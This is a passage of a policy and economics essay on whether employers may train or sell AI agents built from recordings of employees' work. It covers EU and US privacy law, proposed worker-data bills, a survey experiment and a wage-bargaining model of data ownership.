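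A royalty can last longer than a supplement, but it too may stop once the insurer retrains the agent. Ajunwa's proposals include a fund that would avoid this problem. Firms that used workers' data to automate would pay into it, and it would finance a guaranteed income for displaced workers. Nobody would need to trace individual recordings. However, the payment would have little to do with labour and would work much like a tax on automation. A handler who lost her job to an agent could in principle draw on the fund even if her own employer had never recorded her.

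## Recorded work as personal information, and limits on its sale

A year of screen recordings will include a claims handler's message to her doctor as well as the way she checks a plumber's invoice. The invoice check may be valuable as training data and would embarrass nobody. Privacy law mainly addresses records like the message, which has almost no training value but which she would hate a stranger to read. The law protects the person in the recording from exposure and misuse, regardless of who owns the file or how much her know-how is worth.

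Recorded work can expose employees' private information. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026) mentions a leak of 21 million screenshots of employees' computers, some showing emails and passwords. Bodie argues in *Beyond Privacy* that workplace surveillance also extracts value from employees, which a law against intrusion may not address. In the Spirit Airlines sale, Google gave up the most sensitive files and still paid the full $10 million.

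### What European law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Court of Justice reads this broadly. In 2017 it ruled for Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his failed exam paper. It held that his answers were his personal data because they reflected his knowledge and judgement. By the same reasoning, a recorded settlement decision is probably the claims handler's personal data, even though the insurer owns the letter.

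It is also the policyholder's personal data, and any medical details in the claim have stricter protection. Customers' rights may therefore limit an insurer's sale of recordings more than employees' rights do.

An employer needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is usually a poor one. Consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that most employees can refuse their employer. This stops the insurer from relying on a consent clause in the employment contract, but it also makes it harder for a willing worker to agree to a sale.

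The insurer would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which involves three steps:

1. It must have a lawful interest, such as settling claims more cheaply.
2. It must need the data for that purpose. If finished letters or recordings of volunteers would do, it shouldn't record everyone's screen.
3. Its interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people in the data, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

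In 2024 the Court applied this test to a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' contact details to sponsors. It held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, but the sale must be strictly necessary, and the association could have asked its members for consent first. An insurer could also ask its staff for consent, though a regulator might not accept that they were free to refuse.

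The third step could in principle cover the handler's livelihood. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, included people's financial and socioeconomic interests among those to weigh. The handler could argue that an agent built to replace her harms those interests. The insurer would reply that data protection law does not protect her job.

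### Reusing old recordings

Purpose limitation is probably the rule that matters most for existing archives. A company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one unless the person consents or a law allows it. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards.

If the insurer recorded the handler's calls to check their quality, using them to coach her would probably be compatible with that purpose. Using them to train an agent that takes over her job would be much harder to defend, and selling them to a developer would be harder still. But the insurer can announce AI training as a purpose before it makes new recordings. The rule therefore protects people whose work has already been recorded better than it protects new recruits, who must rely on the balancing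 test.

A worker can also object when her employer relies on legitimate interests to use her data. The employer must then stop using it unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. This right to object is the closest the GDPR comes to giving her a veto, and she can use it without proving what her recordings are worth.

### Getting a copy of the recordings

The right of access lets the handler ask for a copy of her personal data, although the insurer may withhold parts to protect customers or trade secrets. The right to portability also lets her obtain data in machine-readable form and pass it to another company. Regulators interpret this right to cover activity logs as well as information a person typed in.

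However, portability applies only when the company relies on consent or a contract, so an insurer that relies on its legitimate interests does not have to give her a portable copy. Even if she obtained one, trade secret law could stop her from giving a rival a file that contained the $3,000 payment limit.

Access rights have been more useful to groups. Veena Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* describes lawsuits that platform workers, such as ride-hailing drivers, won using EU data law. But Dubal thinks the law makes a "category error" by treating workers as autonomous individuals, when employment law puts them under their employer's control. Transparency can let workers see what their employer is doing without giving them any power to change it.

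### National rules and small remedies

The GDPR lets each member state add specific rules for employment, so protection varies between countries. In some, works councils have a say over monitoring. According to IT for Change's *Towards Workers’ Data Collectives*, the European Parliament had proposed much fuller provisions on workers' data than the final regulation contains.

Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employer could not use evidence from a keystroke logger on a web developer's computer, because it had installed the logger without a specific suspicion of serious misconduct. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance, which included software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers.

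Individual workers may receive very little in damages. One German employer sent a worker's salary, home address and tax number to its parent company to test new personnel software. He sued, and the case went to the European Court of Justice. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200. An insurer is likely to worry more about a regulator's power to stop the processing than about claims of that size.

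### What has changed in the EU

In September 2025, the European Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that records with codes in place of names may be personal data for the company that holds the key linking codes to names, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. If the insurer replaces the handler's name with a code and sells the recordings, the developer may therefore fall outside the GDPR. The insurer remains covered and must still tell the handler who will receive the data.

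Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a similar definition to the GDPR, as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The package would also confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to the balancing test. This could help employers, but the draft would also give people an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. A handler could then withdraw her identifiable recordings from training without her reasons being weighed against the insurer's.

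Platform workers have gained more definite rights under a directive that member states had until 2 December 2026 to apply. It bars digital labour platforms from processing workers' private conversations or data on their emotional state. It also gives workers a right to portability for data generated by their work, including ratings. A delivery rider can therefore have a stronger right than an insurance employee to take records to a competitor.

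### US law and the Californian exception

The United States has no general federal privacy law. More than 20 states have adopted laws modelled on a bill first introduced in Washington state in 2019, but Washington has never passed its own version (Kaste, 2026, *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*). The state's attorney general wants legislators to try again. Even if they passed a law on the usual model, it would not help the claims handler, because 18 of the 19 recent state laws that Pauline Kim and Rachel Leavitt examined exclude workers.

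California is the exception, because its consumer privacy law has fully applied since 2023 to employees of the larger businesses it regulates. A worker there can ask what data her employer holds about her, request deletion of some of it, and tell the employer not to sell it. The employer may not punish her for using these rights. The right to stop sales resembles a property rule with the default reversed, since the employer may sell the data until she objects. It covers only sales and some sharing for advertising, so it would not stop an insurer from training its own agent on its employees' data.

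Illinois has a much stricter rule for a narrow kind of data. Its 2008 biometric privacy law bars companies from profiting from fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, and from selling them even with the person's consent. Two lawsuits have alleged that Amazon used employees' facial geometry to train its Rekognition system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Will Companies Keep AI Models Fed With Employee Data?* (2023). But a recorded call is not itself a voiceprint, so the law would not cover most of the handler's recordings.

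The same article points to a remedy that could apply to the trained model. When a company has obtained data illegally, the FTC can seek "algorithmic disgorgement", which requires the company to destroy the algorithms it built with that data. Deleting the agent undoes the training, which deleting a recording would not do. But the remedy requires a violation, and most American employers can lawfully train on their employees' records.

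### Can a way of working be anonymous?

Under both European and Californian law, information stops being personal once nobody can reasonably connect it to an individual. Removing names is not enough, because habits can also identify people. Californian law also requires a company that sells de-identified data to make the buyer promise not to re-identify anyone.

Researchers have tested how well recorded work identifies the person who did it. Alejandro Acien and colleagues built a system that recognises people by their typing rhythm. In tests drawn from 168,000 people using physical keyboards, it had an error rate of about 2.2% when deciding whether two samples came from the same person. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues identified the author of a piece of code among 1,600 programmers with 94% accuracy. Both methods need a sample already linked to the person, which an employer or former colleague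 could easily have.

Ordinary work habits may be enough to identify a person. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers split evenly on whether they open the invoice before the photographs, and on whether they check the address first. Fifteen such habits, if independent of one another, produce 2^15, or 32,768, combinations. In a staff of 1,000, about 97% of people would then have a combination that no colleague shares. In a small office, fewer habits are needed. If only one person handles boat claims, the type of claim is enough to identify her.

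Some of these clues are easy to remove without making the data less useful. An agent does not need the milliseconds between keystrokes, and the usual processing already merges keystrokes into whole actions. But removing the order in which a handler checks documents would make the data less useful, because that order is part of what the developer is buying.

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a result can reveal about one person, shows where the conflict lies. Let *D* be the records of all the handlers and *D′* the same records without hers. A training method *M* meets the standard if, for every set *S* of models it might produce,

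P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S),

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. With ε = 0.1, including her records changes the probability of any outcome by no more than about 10%. The agent is therefore almost as likely to have a given habit whether or not it trained on her work. If she alone distrusts round-number labour charges, the agent cannot reliably learn this from her.

The limit loosens when many people share a habit. For *k* handlers it becomes e^(kε), so if 300 of them distrust round numbers, it is e^30 with ε = 0.1, which is too large to constrain anything in practice. The agent can therefore learn the habit from the group while revealing almost nothing about any one member.

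A common way of working can therefore be anonymous, but a truly distinctive one loses its usefulness when anonymised, because the developer must discard what only that person does. A strict anonymisation standard gives unusual experts some protection, although ordinary de-identification is much weaker. Most handlers don't get this protection. An agent that has learned what 300 of them know can compete with them all, and none of them has a privacy claim against it.

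The European Data Protection Board applies a related test to AI models, treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. If the insurer's agent meets this test, the GDPR no longer governs the model itself.

### Data rights for groups of workers

Kim and Leavitt argue in *Data Rights for Workers* (2026) that extending consumer privacy law to employees would do little to solve this problem. Consumer law assumes that people deal with a company at a distance and can go elsewhere. An employee depends on her employer for income and, in the US, often for health insurance. The employer also has better reasons to hold her data, since it can't run payroll or investigate a complaint if each employee may delete her file.

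Their main argument is that each worker's data affects everyone. An employer can use anonymous totals to set a faster pace for a whole warehouse, or to find the departments where a union is gaining support. De-identification prevents neither. The Regulatory Review reports that Kim and Leavitt would give union representatives access to the data employers use to set wages, and require employers to involve workers in decisions about data practices.

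This diagnosis fits AI training well. The handler's refusal has little effect if the agent can learn from 999 colleagues, and their consent affects her pay as much as her own does. The proposed solution is less complete, because it has no detailed model and most American workers have no union to exercise such rights. Kim and Leavitt suggest that state experiments with labour rules for particular industries could show what works.

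### Washington's Worker Data Privacy Act

In late 2026 Mary Fosse, a Democratic member of Washington State's House of Representatives, proposed the Worker Data Privacy Act. Wilkins reports that the bill would restrict employers from selling or transferring data collected from their workers, and would prohibit sales even of de-identified records. It is meant to stop employers from reusing emails and Slack messages to train their own AI models or other companies'. At the start of December the bill was still a proposal, ahead of the legislative session that opens in January.

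The Washington State Labor Council supports it. Its secretary-treasurer, Cherika Carter, said the law should "protect every worker, whether they have a union or not". Her position is a reasonable response to the Spirit case, in which workers got better terms because their union could afford to object in court.

A ban on selling such records is what Calabresi and Melamed call an inalienability rule, provided it applies even when workers consent. It takes away the employer's power to sell without giving that power to anyone else. But the ban applies only to employers, so a claims handler could still film herself settling an invented claim and sell the film.

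Washington legislators had already considered a narrower approach in HB 1672, a 2025 bill that would have restricted electronic monitoring and automated employment decisions. The bill failed to leave the House that year and returned in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington Advances Bills Regulating Employer Use of AI and Electronic Monitoring*.

### California's AB 2027 and other bills

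AB 2027, a bill California considered earlier in 2026, would have barred employers from using a worker's personal information to train AI to "replicate, automate, or replace" a worker's job, or from giving it to anyone else for that purpose. The bill would have covered contractors and public employees, and workers or their unions could have sued for up to $500 per violation.

The bill's much broader March version would have let employers collect worker data only when strictly necessary for administering employment or meeting specific obligations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2027* (2026). An April amendment replaced "worker data" with "personal information", which excludes de-identified data under California law. Under the amended bill, an insurer could have removed workers' names from the data and still used it to train its agent.

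The ban also depended on the purpose of the training. It would clearly have covered an insurer that used workers' records to build a claims agent, but a developer that bought the same records to improve a general-purpose model could have denied that it meant to replace any particular job.

Unions sponsored the bill, and the privacy group Oakland Privacy supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that it would restrict AI that helps workers. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection partly agreed in their analysis, *AB 2027* (2026). They suggested that the bill's author reconsider the bans on replication and automation, because automating a repetitive task can leave a worker with more interesting ones. Counties and cities also opposed the bill, saying they already bargain with their employees over AI.

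The bill stalled in committee on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026). On 30 September the governor signed several other workplace AI laws, including a ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions and a requirement for human oversight when AI contributes to a dismissal, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). None of the laws it lists restricts training AI on workers' records or selling those records. New Jersey's proposed FAIR Act similarly deals with surveillance, discrimination and workers' say in how employers use AI, according to FAIR Act NJ, the campaign for the bill.

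The table compares how the main rules would treat the handler's recordings.

| Rule | Insurer trains its own agent on named records | Insurer sells named records | Insurer sells de-identified records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Allowed if it passes the balancing and purpose tests | Same tests, harder to pass | Largely free if the data are truly anonymous |
| Most US state privacy laws | No limit for employees' data | No limit | No limit |
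| California's privacy law | Allowed with notice, within limits on purpose | Allowed unless she opts out | Allowed if the buyer promises not to re-identify |
| California's AB 2027 (stalled) | Banned if meant to replicate, automate or replace a job | Banned for the same purpose | Allowed |
| Washington's proposed act | Restricted, according to reports | Restricted, according to reports | Banned |

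### What a ban would cost

A ban on training AI on recorded work would prevent more useful tools than a ban on selling the records. It would have blocked the customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, which learned from recorded conversations, whereas under a sales ban an employer could still build tools from its own files.

A sales ban may reduce competition. A large insurer may have enough recordings to train a good agent, while a firm with twelve handlers would have to rent one trained by a developer on other companies' data. If the ban makes rented agents worse, it favours the largest employers, and handlers may have fewer employers to choose from.

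Broad wording can also cover people the drafters did not have in mind. The Insights Association warned in *California Bill Defeated Would Have Prohibited Synthetic Data and AI Training* that AB 2027 might have treated paid participants in market research as contractors. This could have prevented researchers from using their answers to create simulated participants. The association asked for an exemption, which would be easy to write.

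Some workers would rather be paid for their data than have its sale banned. In a comment on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Ajunwa wrote that workers "should share in the profits" when employers use their data to automate the workplace. A ban leaves no profits from sales to share. If the handler would accept a 20% royalty on a $5,000 sale, the ban costs her $1,000 for each buyer.

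She may still be better off with a ban on the sale. In the earlier wage example, the sale lowered her outside option to $4,000 a month and cut her wage by $1,000. A ban that prevented this would save her $1,000 every month, far more than one royalty payment.

But developers can buy similar data elsewhere. They might use recordings from insurers in Ohio, or pay retired handlers to film themselves settling invented claims. If her outside option still falls to $4,200, the ban is worth only $100 a month to her. General skills are the easiest to record elsewhere, so a ban in one state would probably do more to keep a firm's own methods off the market than to protect its workers' wages. The people paid to make the replacement recordings would benefit, and they would know what they were selling.

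The best argument for a sales ban may be its effect on how much employers record and keep. In a brief filed in the Spirit case and quoted in *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*, the privacy group EPIC argued that employers who can sell worker data as an asset "will be encouraged to collect as much data as possible and store it indefinitely". A ban removes that incentive, though an employer that wants to train its own agent still has a reason to record. Limits on how long employers may keep recordings would address both motives and reduce the damage from a leak.

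## Firm, individual or group ownership: an economic model and a survey experiment

Instead of banning sales, the law could let each worker own her recordings and sell them for whatever she can get. Kim and Leavitt doubt that rights held by individuals can protect people whose data affect one another. For *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed American workers about AI training, then formalised that doubt in a model of what happens to pay when the firm, each worker or the whole workforce controls the recordings. Individual ownership was the most popular rule in the survey, but in the model it can leave workers worse off than if nobody had recorded them.

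### How workers react to AI training

In early 2025 Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 full-time US employees through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Most of them thought they had know-how that their employers had never written down. More than 80% thought this about dealing with clients, for example. But fewer than one in ten correctly answered all three questions about how much AI depends on examples from people.

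The researchers then showed each participant one of two short animated videos, chosen at random. Both described AI that answers customers, files expense reports and makes slides, but only one explained that such AI learns from recordings of workers. That video also warned that employers own the data and that AI can go on using a worker's expertise after she leaves, so its effects may come partly from reminding participants about job security.

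The table shows how many people said afterwards that they would hold something back. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the videos made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Response | Control video | Recording video | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% | 0.236 |
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% | 0.030 |
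| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% | 0.065 |
| Unwilling to share work-related private messages | 18.2% | 23.9% | 0.082 |
| Unwilling to share prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% | 0.062 |
| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | 13.3% | 0.360 |
| Would do worse work if monitored | 7.5% | 7.7% | 0.881 |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | 22.9% | 0.063 |

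Only the result on documentation is statistically significant on its own, and one of eight comparisons could easily be significant by chance. But all eight differences are in the same direction, and the average refusal rate across the first five measures showed a statistically significant rise, from 12.8% to 17.2%. This is fairly good evidence that people would share less if they knew about the training. The evidence that they would work more slowly is weak, and there is almost none that they would do worse work.

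All of these answers are statements of intent, and it is easier to refuse monitoring in a survey than in front of a manager. The sample is also unusual, since about 72% of participants managed somebody and 34% were unionised, compared with around a tenth of US employees.

### What people charge for their own data

Cullen and colleagues also asked about the survey answers that participants were already selling. They described a plan to build an AI model that answers surveys as people would, and asked to train it on that day's responses. Among people who had seen the control video, 5.1% refused, compared with 8.0% of those who had seen the recording video. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

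The researchers then asked what each person would charge for a 100-minute survey designed to train the model. The average was $49 after the control video and $63 after the recording video. A randomly chosen half of the sample were also told that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. In that half, the averages were $37 and $42. Neither increase is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that people who know about AI training demand more money.

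The reminder about competition may matter more than the video. Among people who had seen the control video, those who got the reminder set a price about $12 lower, although the draft reports no significance test for that comparison. If people lower their price when they hear that others could replace them, an employer with many similar workers can easily keep payments down.

A later version of the study, dated March 2026, found a much larger effect when money was at stake. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, this version had 971 participants, and those who saw the recording video were told that AI could also train on their own survey answers. The researchers then offered participants $10 for data they had already supplied. Of those who had seen the recording video, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. With nearly 500 people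 in each group, a 16-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This is stronger evidence than the stated intentions, because people gave up real money. But someone who turns down $10 from a researcher risks much less than someone who refuses her employer. The participants also earn part of their income from surveys, so an AI that answers surveys directly threatens that income.

### Which rule workers prefer

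The September draft also tested support for the present legal position, with a statement that an employer who pays for the work should have the right to its products, including recordings of how people did it. Half of those who had seen the control video agreed and 14% disagreed. After the recording video, 47% agreed and 22% disagreed, so employer ownership still had about twice as many supporters as opponents among people who had just heard that it could help to replace them. The share who strongly disagreed nearly doubled, from 5.8% to 11.3%, a statistically strong result.

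People who had seen the recording video then considered three other policies. The average pay cut in the table counts people who didn't mind either way as zero and people who wanted extra pay to accept a policy as a negative amount.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Average pay cut accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker may refuse to share her data or sell it | 63.8% | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| Workers in the same role decide and sell together | 46.0% | 16.6% | 1.1% |
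| No AI training on data from ordinary work | 45.7% | 8.1% | 0.5% |

The draft's text reports about 70% support for individual ownership, but its chart shows 63.8%. The text also says that most people supported all three policies, but the chart shows less than half supporting two of them. Individual ownership has the most support in both, though around 70% of people would not accept a pay cut for any of the three.

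Individual ownership may appeal to people for reasons other than money. As the survey described it, workers could say no, and the employer would then have to leave their data out. Someone who dislikes the idea of a digital copy of herself might value the right to refuse even if nobody would pay for her data. Under group ownership, she would have to accept her colleagues' decision, which may be why that option attracted the most opposition.

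### How the model works

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, workers reveal know-how by doing their jobs. The firm trains an AI agent on recordings of that work and can use the agent in the second period, when the firm and workers negotiate wages again. A contract can't require a worker to reveal everything she knows, because the firm doesn't yet know what that is. Neither side can commit to a second-period job or wage in the first period.

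The second-period wage follows from the earlier bargaining formula, with two changes. Workers have no other job to go to, so *o* is zero. The firm fills each position with whichever produces more, the worker or the agent. Suppose *n* identical workers each produce *y*, the agent produces *a* in each position, and *g* is a worker's share of the surplus.

With no recording, the firm gets *y* if it reaches a deal with a worker and nothing if it doesn't. Her wage is

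w = g × y.

If the firm owns the recordings, it can fall back on the agent when the two sides disagree. A deal is worth only what she adds beyond the agent, and if the agent is better than she is, she adds nothing:

w = g × max(y − a, 0).

If she owns her recordings, a disagreement costs the firm both her labour and her data. Let *a₋* be the agent's output per position without her data. Her wage is then

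w = g × {max(y, a) − a₋ + (n − 1) × [max(y, a) − max(y, a₋)]}.

The deal adds max(y, a) − a₋ in her own position. The rest comes from her data improving the agent in her colleagues' positions.

If the group owns all the recordings and negotiates as one, a disagreement leaves the firm with no workers and no agent. An equal split gives each member

w = g × max(y, a).

Suppose three workers each produce 10 and reveal everything they know, with g = 0.5 and amounts in thousands of dollars a month. The agent produces 12 in each position. Individual ownership needs two rows in the table because the result depends on how the agent learns. If the agent copies the best worker, its output is 1.2 times that worker's, and removing one person's data changes nothing. If contributions add up, its output is 0.4 times the workers' total, and removing one worker's data reduces it to 8. That worker's deal is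 then worth 4 in her own position and 2 in each of the other two, for a total of 8, of which she gets half.

| Who controls the recordings | Wage per worker | Firm's income | Wage per worker if the agent produces only 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Firm | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| Each worker, agent copies the best | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| Each worker, contributions add up | 4 | 24 | 2.3 |
| Group | 6 | 18 | 5 |

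Group ownership is the only rule under which workers receive more than they would earn with no recording. Each member receives 6, which is the 5 she would have earned without the agent plus half of the extra 2 it produces in her position. The firm pays this because the group could otherwise withhold the recordings, not in return for work. At 12, the agent outperforms every worker, so the firm no longer needs their labour. The members have an income and bargaining power but no useful work, and a trainee has nowhere to learn the job.

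If the agent produces only 8, the workers keep their jobs. Group ownership then keeps their pay at 5, while every other rule for recorded work cuts it by at least half. In both cases, group ownership mainly preserves the old wage.

### What one worker's sale does to her colleagues

In the model, a worker who agrees to stay also agrees to the use of her data. Separating the two decisions makes the harm from individual sales easier to see. Suppose the agent copies the best worker, nobody has yet agreed to the training, and one worker offers to sell her recordings, which are enough on their own to build an agent that produces 12. The deal is worth 12 in her own position and 2 in each of her colleagues', so her half is 8, 3 more than she earned before. Her colleagues' wages fall from 5 to 0 because the agent outperforms them.

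The other workers can try to sell too, but the firm already has what it needs. Once it holds three interchangeable sets of recordings, it can do without any one of them, so all three workers get 0. When one worker's data weaken the others' bargaining position, Cullen and colleagues call the harm a competition externality.

Better bargaining skills don't solve this problem. Cullen and colleagues prove that with at least three identical workers whose data are perfect substitutes, individual ownership always pays workers less than no recording does, even if each worker keeps the whole surplus from her deal. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 1 doubles the wage without recording from 5 to 10 but leaves the wage under individual ownership at 0.

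How much an owner can charge depends more on how quickly additional recordings lose value than on how many owners there are. If workers' contributions were additive, individual ownership would suit a large workforce. With six or more workers and an agent that still produces 12, each would earn 6, the same as under group ownership, because each person's data would improve the agent a little in every position.

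The insurer is unlikely to face that case. Suppose it has 1,000 claims handlers, and doubling the number it records raises the agent's output by only 7%. Leaving out one handler lowers the output from 12 to about 11.999. Across 1,000 positions, the loss is about 1.2, so that handler gets about 0.6, or $600 a month, compared with $5,000 if the insurer had recorded nobody.

An outright sale would weaken the worker further, because she would give up the chance she has in the model to bargain again in the second period, when she can still withdraw her data. The Indian workers who film themselves usually receive one payment, which Policy Circle says leaves all later value with the owner of the file. A worker who sells this way must set her price before anyone knows how good the agent will be.

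### When workers hide what they know

If the firm owns the recordings, workers in the model have a reason to reveal less in the first period. Hiding knowledge takes effort and lowers output, but it also keeps the future agent weak. The Chinese tools that strip useful knowledge from skill files are a real example of this behaviour.

In the model, the more a worker's colleagues have revealed, the less she gains by hiding what she knows. Suppose the agent copies the best worker, and both of the claims handler's colleagues hide everything. If she reveals all she knows, her next wage falls from 5 to 0, so she will hide it too unless hiding costs her more than 5. If even one colleague reveals everything, the agent reaches 12 whatever she does, so she gains nothing by hiding.

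The survey results suggest that an insurer would have little trouble finding people willing to share what they know. Even after watching the recording video, only 14% of participants were unwilling to document their work. Withholding could still matter where only a few people know something, such as how the insurer settles boat claims.

Cullen and colleagues also show that firm ownership can leave both sides worse off than no recording. If hiding is free, every worker hides everything, the firm earns nothing in the first period, and it has no agent in the second. Their proof assumes that the agent can never produce more than a worker, so it doesn't cover an agent that produces 12 where a worker produces 10. In that case there is also an outcome in which everybody shares because hiding is pointless. Over two equally important periods, the firm would then earn 15 + 36 = 51, compared with 30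 if it recorded nobody.

Total hiding is also an extreme assumption. An insurer may not know how a handler reached a settlement, but it can count the claims she settles and would soon notice if she settled none.

Firms might therefore prefer group ownership only if they expect a lot of hiding. In the example, a firm that accepts group ownership earns 15 + 18 = 33 over the two periods. If it owned the recordings instead, it would earn 15 if everyone hid everything and 51 if everyone shared. A firm that thinks its staff will share anyway has no reason to give up ownership voluntarily.

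A firm that feared workers would hide information could promise not to train on the recordings, and the model implies that both sides can gain from such a promise. But workers have to believe it, and a later chief executive or a buyer in bankruptcy may want to break it. Individual and group ownership avoid this problem by requiring the firm to reach an agreement before it uses the data. Under either rule, a worker never earns less by revealing more, so she has no reason to hide anything. Individual ownership can therefore raise output even when it lowers wages.

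### Other jobs and other data

The model assumes a single firm and no other jobs. If each worker could earn 6 at a rival, as in the earlier wage example, she would earn 8 without recording. Under firm ownership, she would move to the rival when the agent reached 12 and earn 6 instead of 0. Other jobs therefore make firm ownership much less harmful, provided that rivals would still hire her.

Group ownership would also pay the members more, because they could license their recordings and then work for rivals. With a licence, the firm's three positions would produce 36 without taking anyone away from another job. The group's half would be 18, which gives each member 6 on top of the 6 earned from a rival. This is the most favourable result in any version of the example, but it would disappear if the firm rented the agent to those rivals and they stopped hiring.

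The case for group ownership depends more heavily on the assumption that the firm has no agent without the group's recordings. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, synthetic data and recordings from other people. If these sources alone produced an agent with an output of 9, the group's consent would add only 3 per position, and each member would get 1.5. That is less than a third of the 5 that workers earned before such agents existed, though a ban on using their recordings would leave them with only 0.5 each. If outside sources produced an agent with an output of 12, the group would get nothing.

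The advantage of group ownership depends on how much the group knows that developers can't get elsewhere, and it shrinks whenever general-purpose models improve.

### Unequal workers and data that complement each other

The group in the model has no internal disputes, but real colleagues differ in skill, and the best may expect to do better alone. Suppose one worker produces 10 and the other two produce 4 each, and the agent again produces 1.2 times as much as the best worker whose data it has. In each of the three positions, it would produce 12 with the top worker's data and 4.8 without them, so her data are worth 21.6 to the firm. She could earn 10.8 by selling alone, while an equal split of the group's 18 would give her 6.

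She has reason to leave the group, but the group can afford to keep her. If it paid her 11 and the others 3.5 each, all three would earn more than they would alone or without any recording. They would have to agree on what her recordings are worth, though, and a top handler has an incentive to exaggerate. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that people who produce information should bargain with AI companies as a group, and calls for better ways to measure how particular data affect a model. Such measurements would help a group divide its income as well as negotiate it.

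Unequal pay can't solve the problem when workers are interchangeable. In the earlier example, the first of three equal workers to sell could get 8, but the group can't pay all three workers 8 each with only 18 to share. It needs a rule that prevents members from selling alone. Group ownership therefore limits the freedom that made individual ownership popular in the survey.

The model also assumes that workers' data are substitutes, or at best add up. But some recordings are complements, meaning that they are worth more together, and individual ownership can then lead to the holdout problem from Guidacres. Suppose the agent produces 12 with all three workers' data and nothing if any one worker's data is missing. Each worker could then stop the whole project, and individual ownership would pay her 8. The firm would keep 12, less than the 15 it earns without recording anyone, so it wouldn't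 build the agent.

A real insurer probably has some workers whose data is interchangeable and some whose data is unique. If it had 300 burst-pipe specialists, owning their data would earn each of them little, because the insurer could use a colleague's instead. The only person who handles boat claims could charge a lot for their data if the insurer wanted an AI agent that settled every kind of claim. Individual ownership would therefore mostly reward people who are already hard to replace.

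### Whether a worker can withdraw her data

In the economic model, individual ownership works only if the firm can leave out the data of a worker who refuses. This is easy before training but very hard once her contribution is spread across the AI model's weights. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) explains that retraining the AI model without her data is costly, while approximate methods of removal are hard to verify and can damage what it learned from others.

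The problem gets worse as the firm reuses the recordings. Ekelhart and colleagues describe how a customer-support worker's correction can become a log entry, then a training example, then part of a model, and then part of that model's successor. Requiring the employer to delete logs after ninety days has little effect on a model trained on them in the second week.

In the example where contributions add up, a worker who could remove her data from the agent would earn 4. If the agent has already been trained on her data and the firm may keep using it, refusing has no effect and she gets 0, as under firm ownership. Her right to refuse is therefore worth the most before the first training run, which is also when she knows the least about what the agent will do.

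A group may find it easier to enforce its rights, because a court could order the firm to delete the whole agent, or the add-on module that contains its training on the group's work, without separating one member's contribution from another's. Ekelhart and colleagues note that firms can delete such modules whole but can't remove one worker's share from them. The economic model favours group ownership because it removes competition between sellers, and the way AI systems store what they learn is a separate, technical reason to favour it.

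Both kinds of ownership need records of who contributed what. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording each contribution when a system stores or transforms it, along with its purpose, its confidentiality and any later model that depends on it. Reconstructing this history later is much harder. An insurer without these records can't show that it left out the data of a handler who refused, even if it did.

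### People who are not yet in the job

No new workers arrive in the model's second period, but in a real office, people who apply for jobs next year have no recordings to sell and no vote in the group. If the agent produces 12, the current handlers could accept 6 each and let the insurer stop hiring. They would all gain, while applicants would lose the wage and the chance to learn the trade.

New workers can also weaken the group. An insurer could hire recruits who agree to recording from the first day and use their data to replace the group's. Their recordings would be poor at first, but an experienced recruit could supply good ones quickly. A group right might therefore lose its value within a few years unless new employees joined the group automatically.

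### Two other theories of data markets

Economists had already found that data can sell for too little when one person's data reveal something about other people. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asu Ozdaglar model a platform that buys data from users who value their privacy. If people similar to a user have shared their data, the platform can guess much about her. She then has little privacy left to protect, so she sells her own data cheaply. Prices can fall close to zero even though people would pay a lot to keep everyone's data private.

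In both theories a low price is a poor measure of the harm, but the harms differ. In *Too Much Data*, people lose privacy that they value more than the platform values the information, so closing the market can make society better off overall. In Cullen and colleagues' model, individual sales maximise output, and the firm gains what the workers lose. The privacy theory is therefore a reason to ban some sales, while the wage theory is mainly a reason to change who gets paid. Recorded work can cause both harms, since an agent trained on the work of 999 claims handlers may predict fairly well how the thousandth works.

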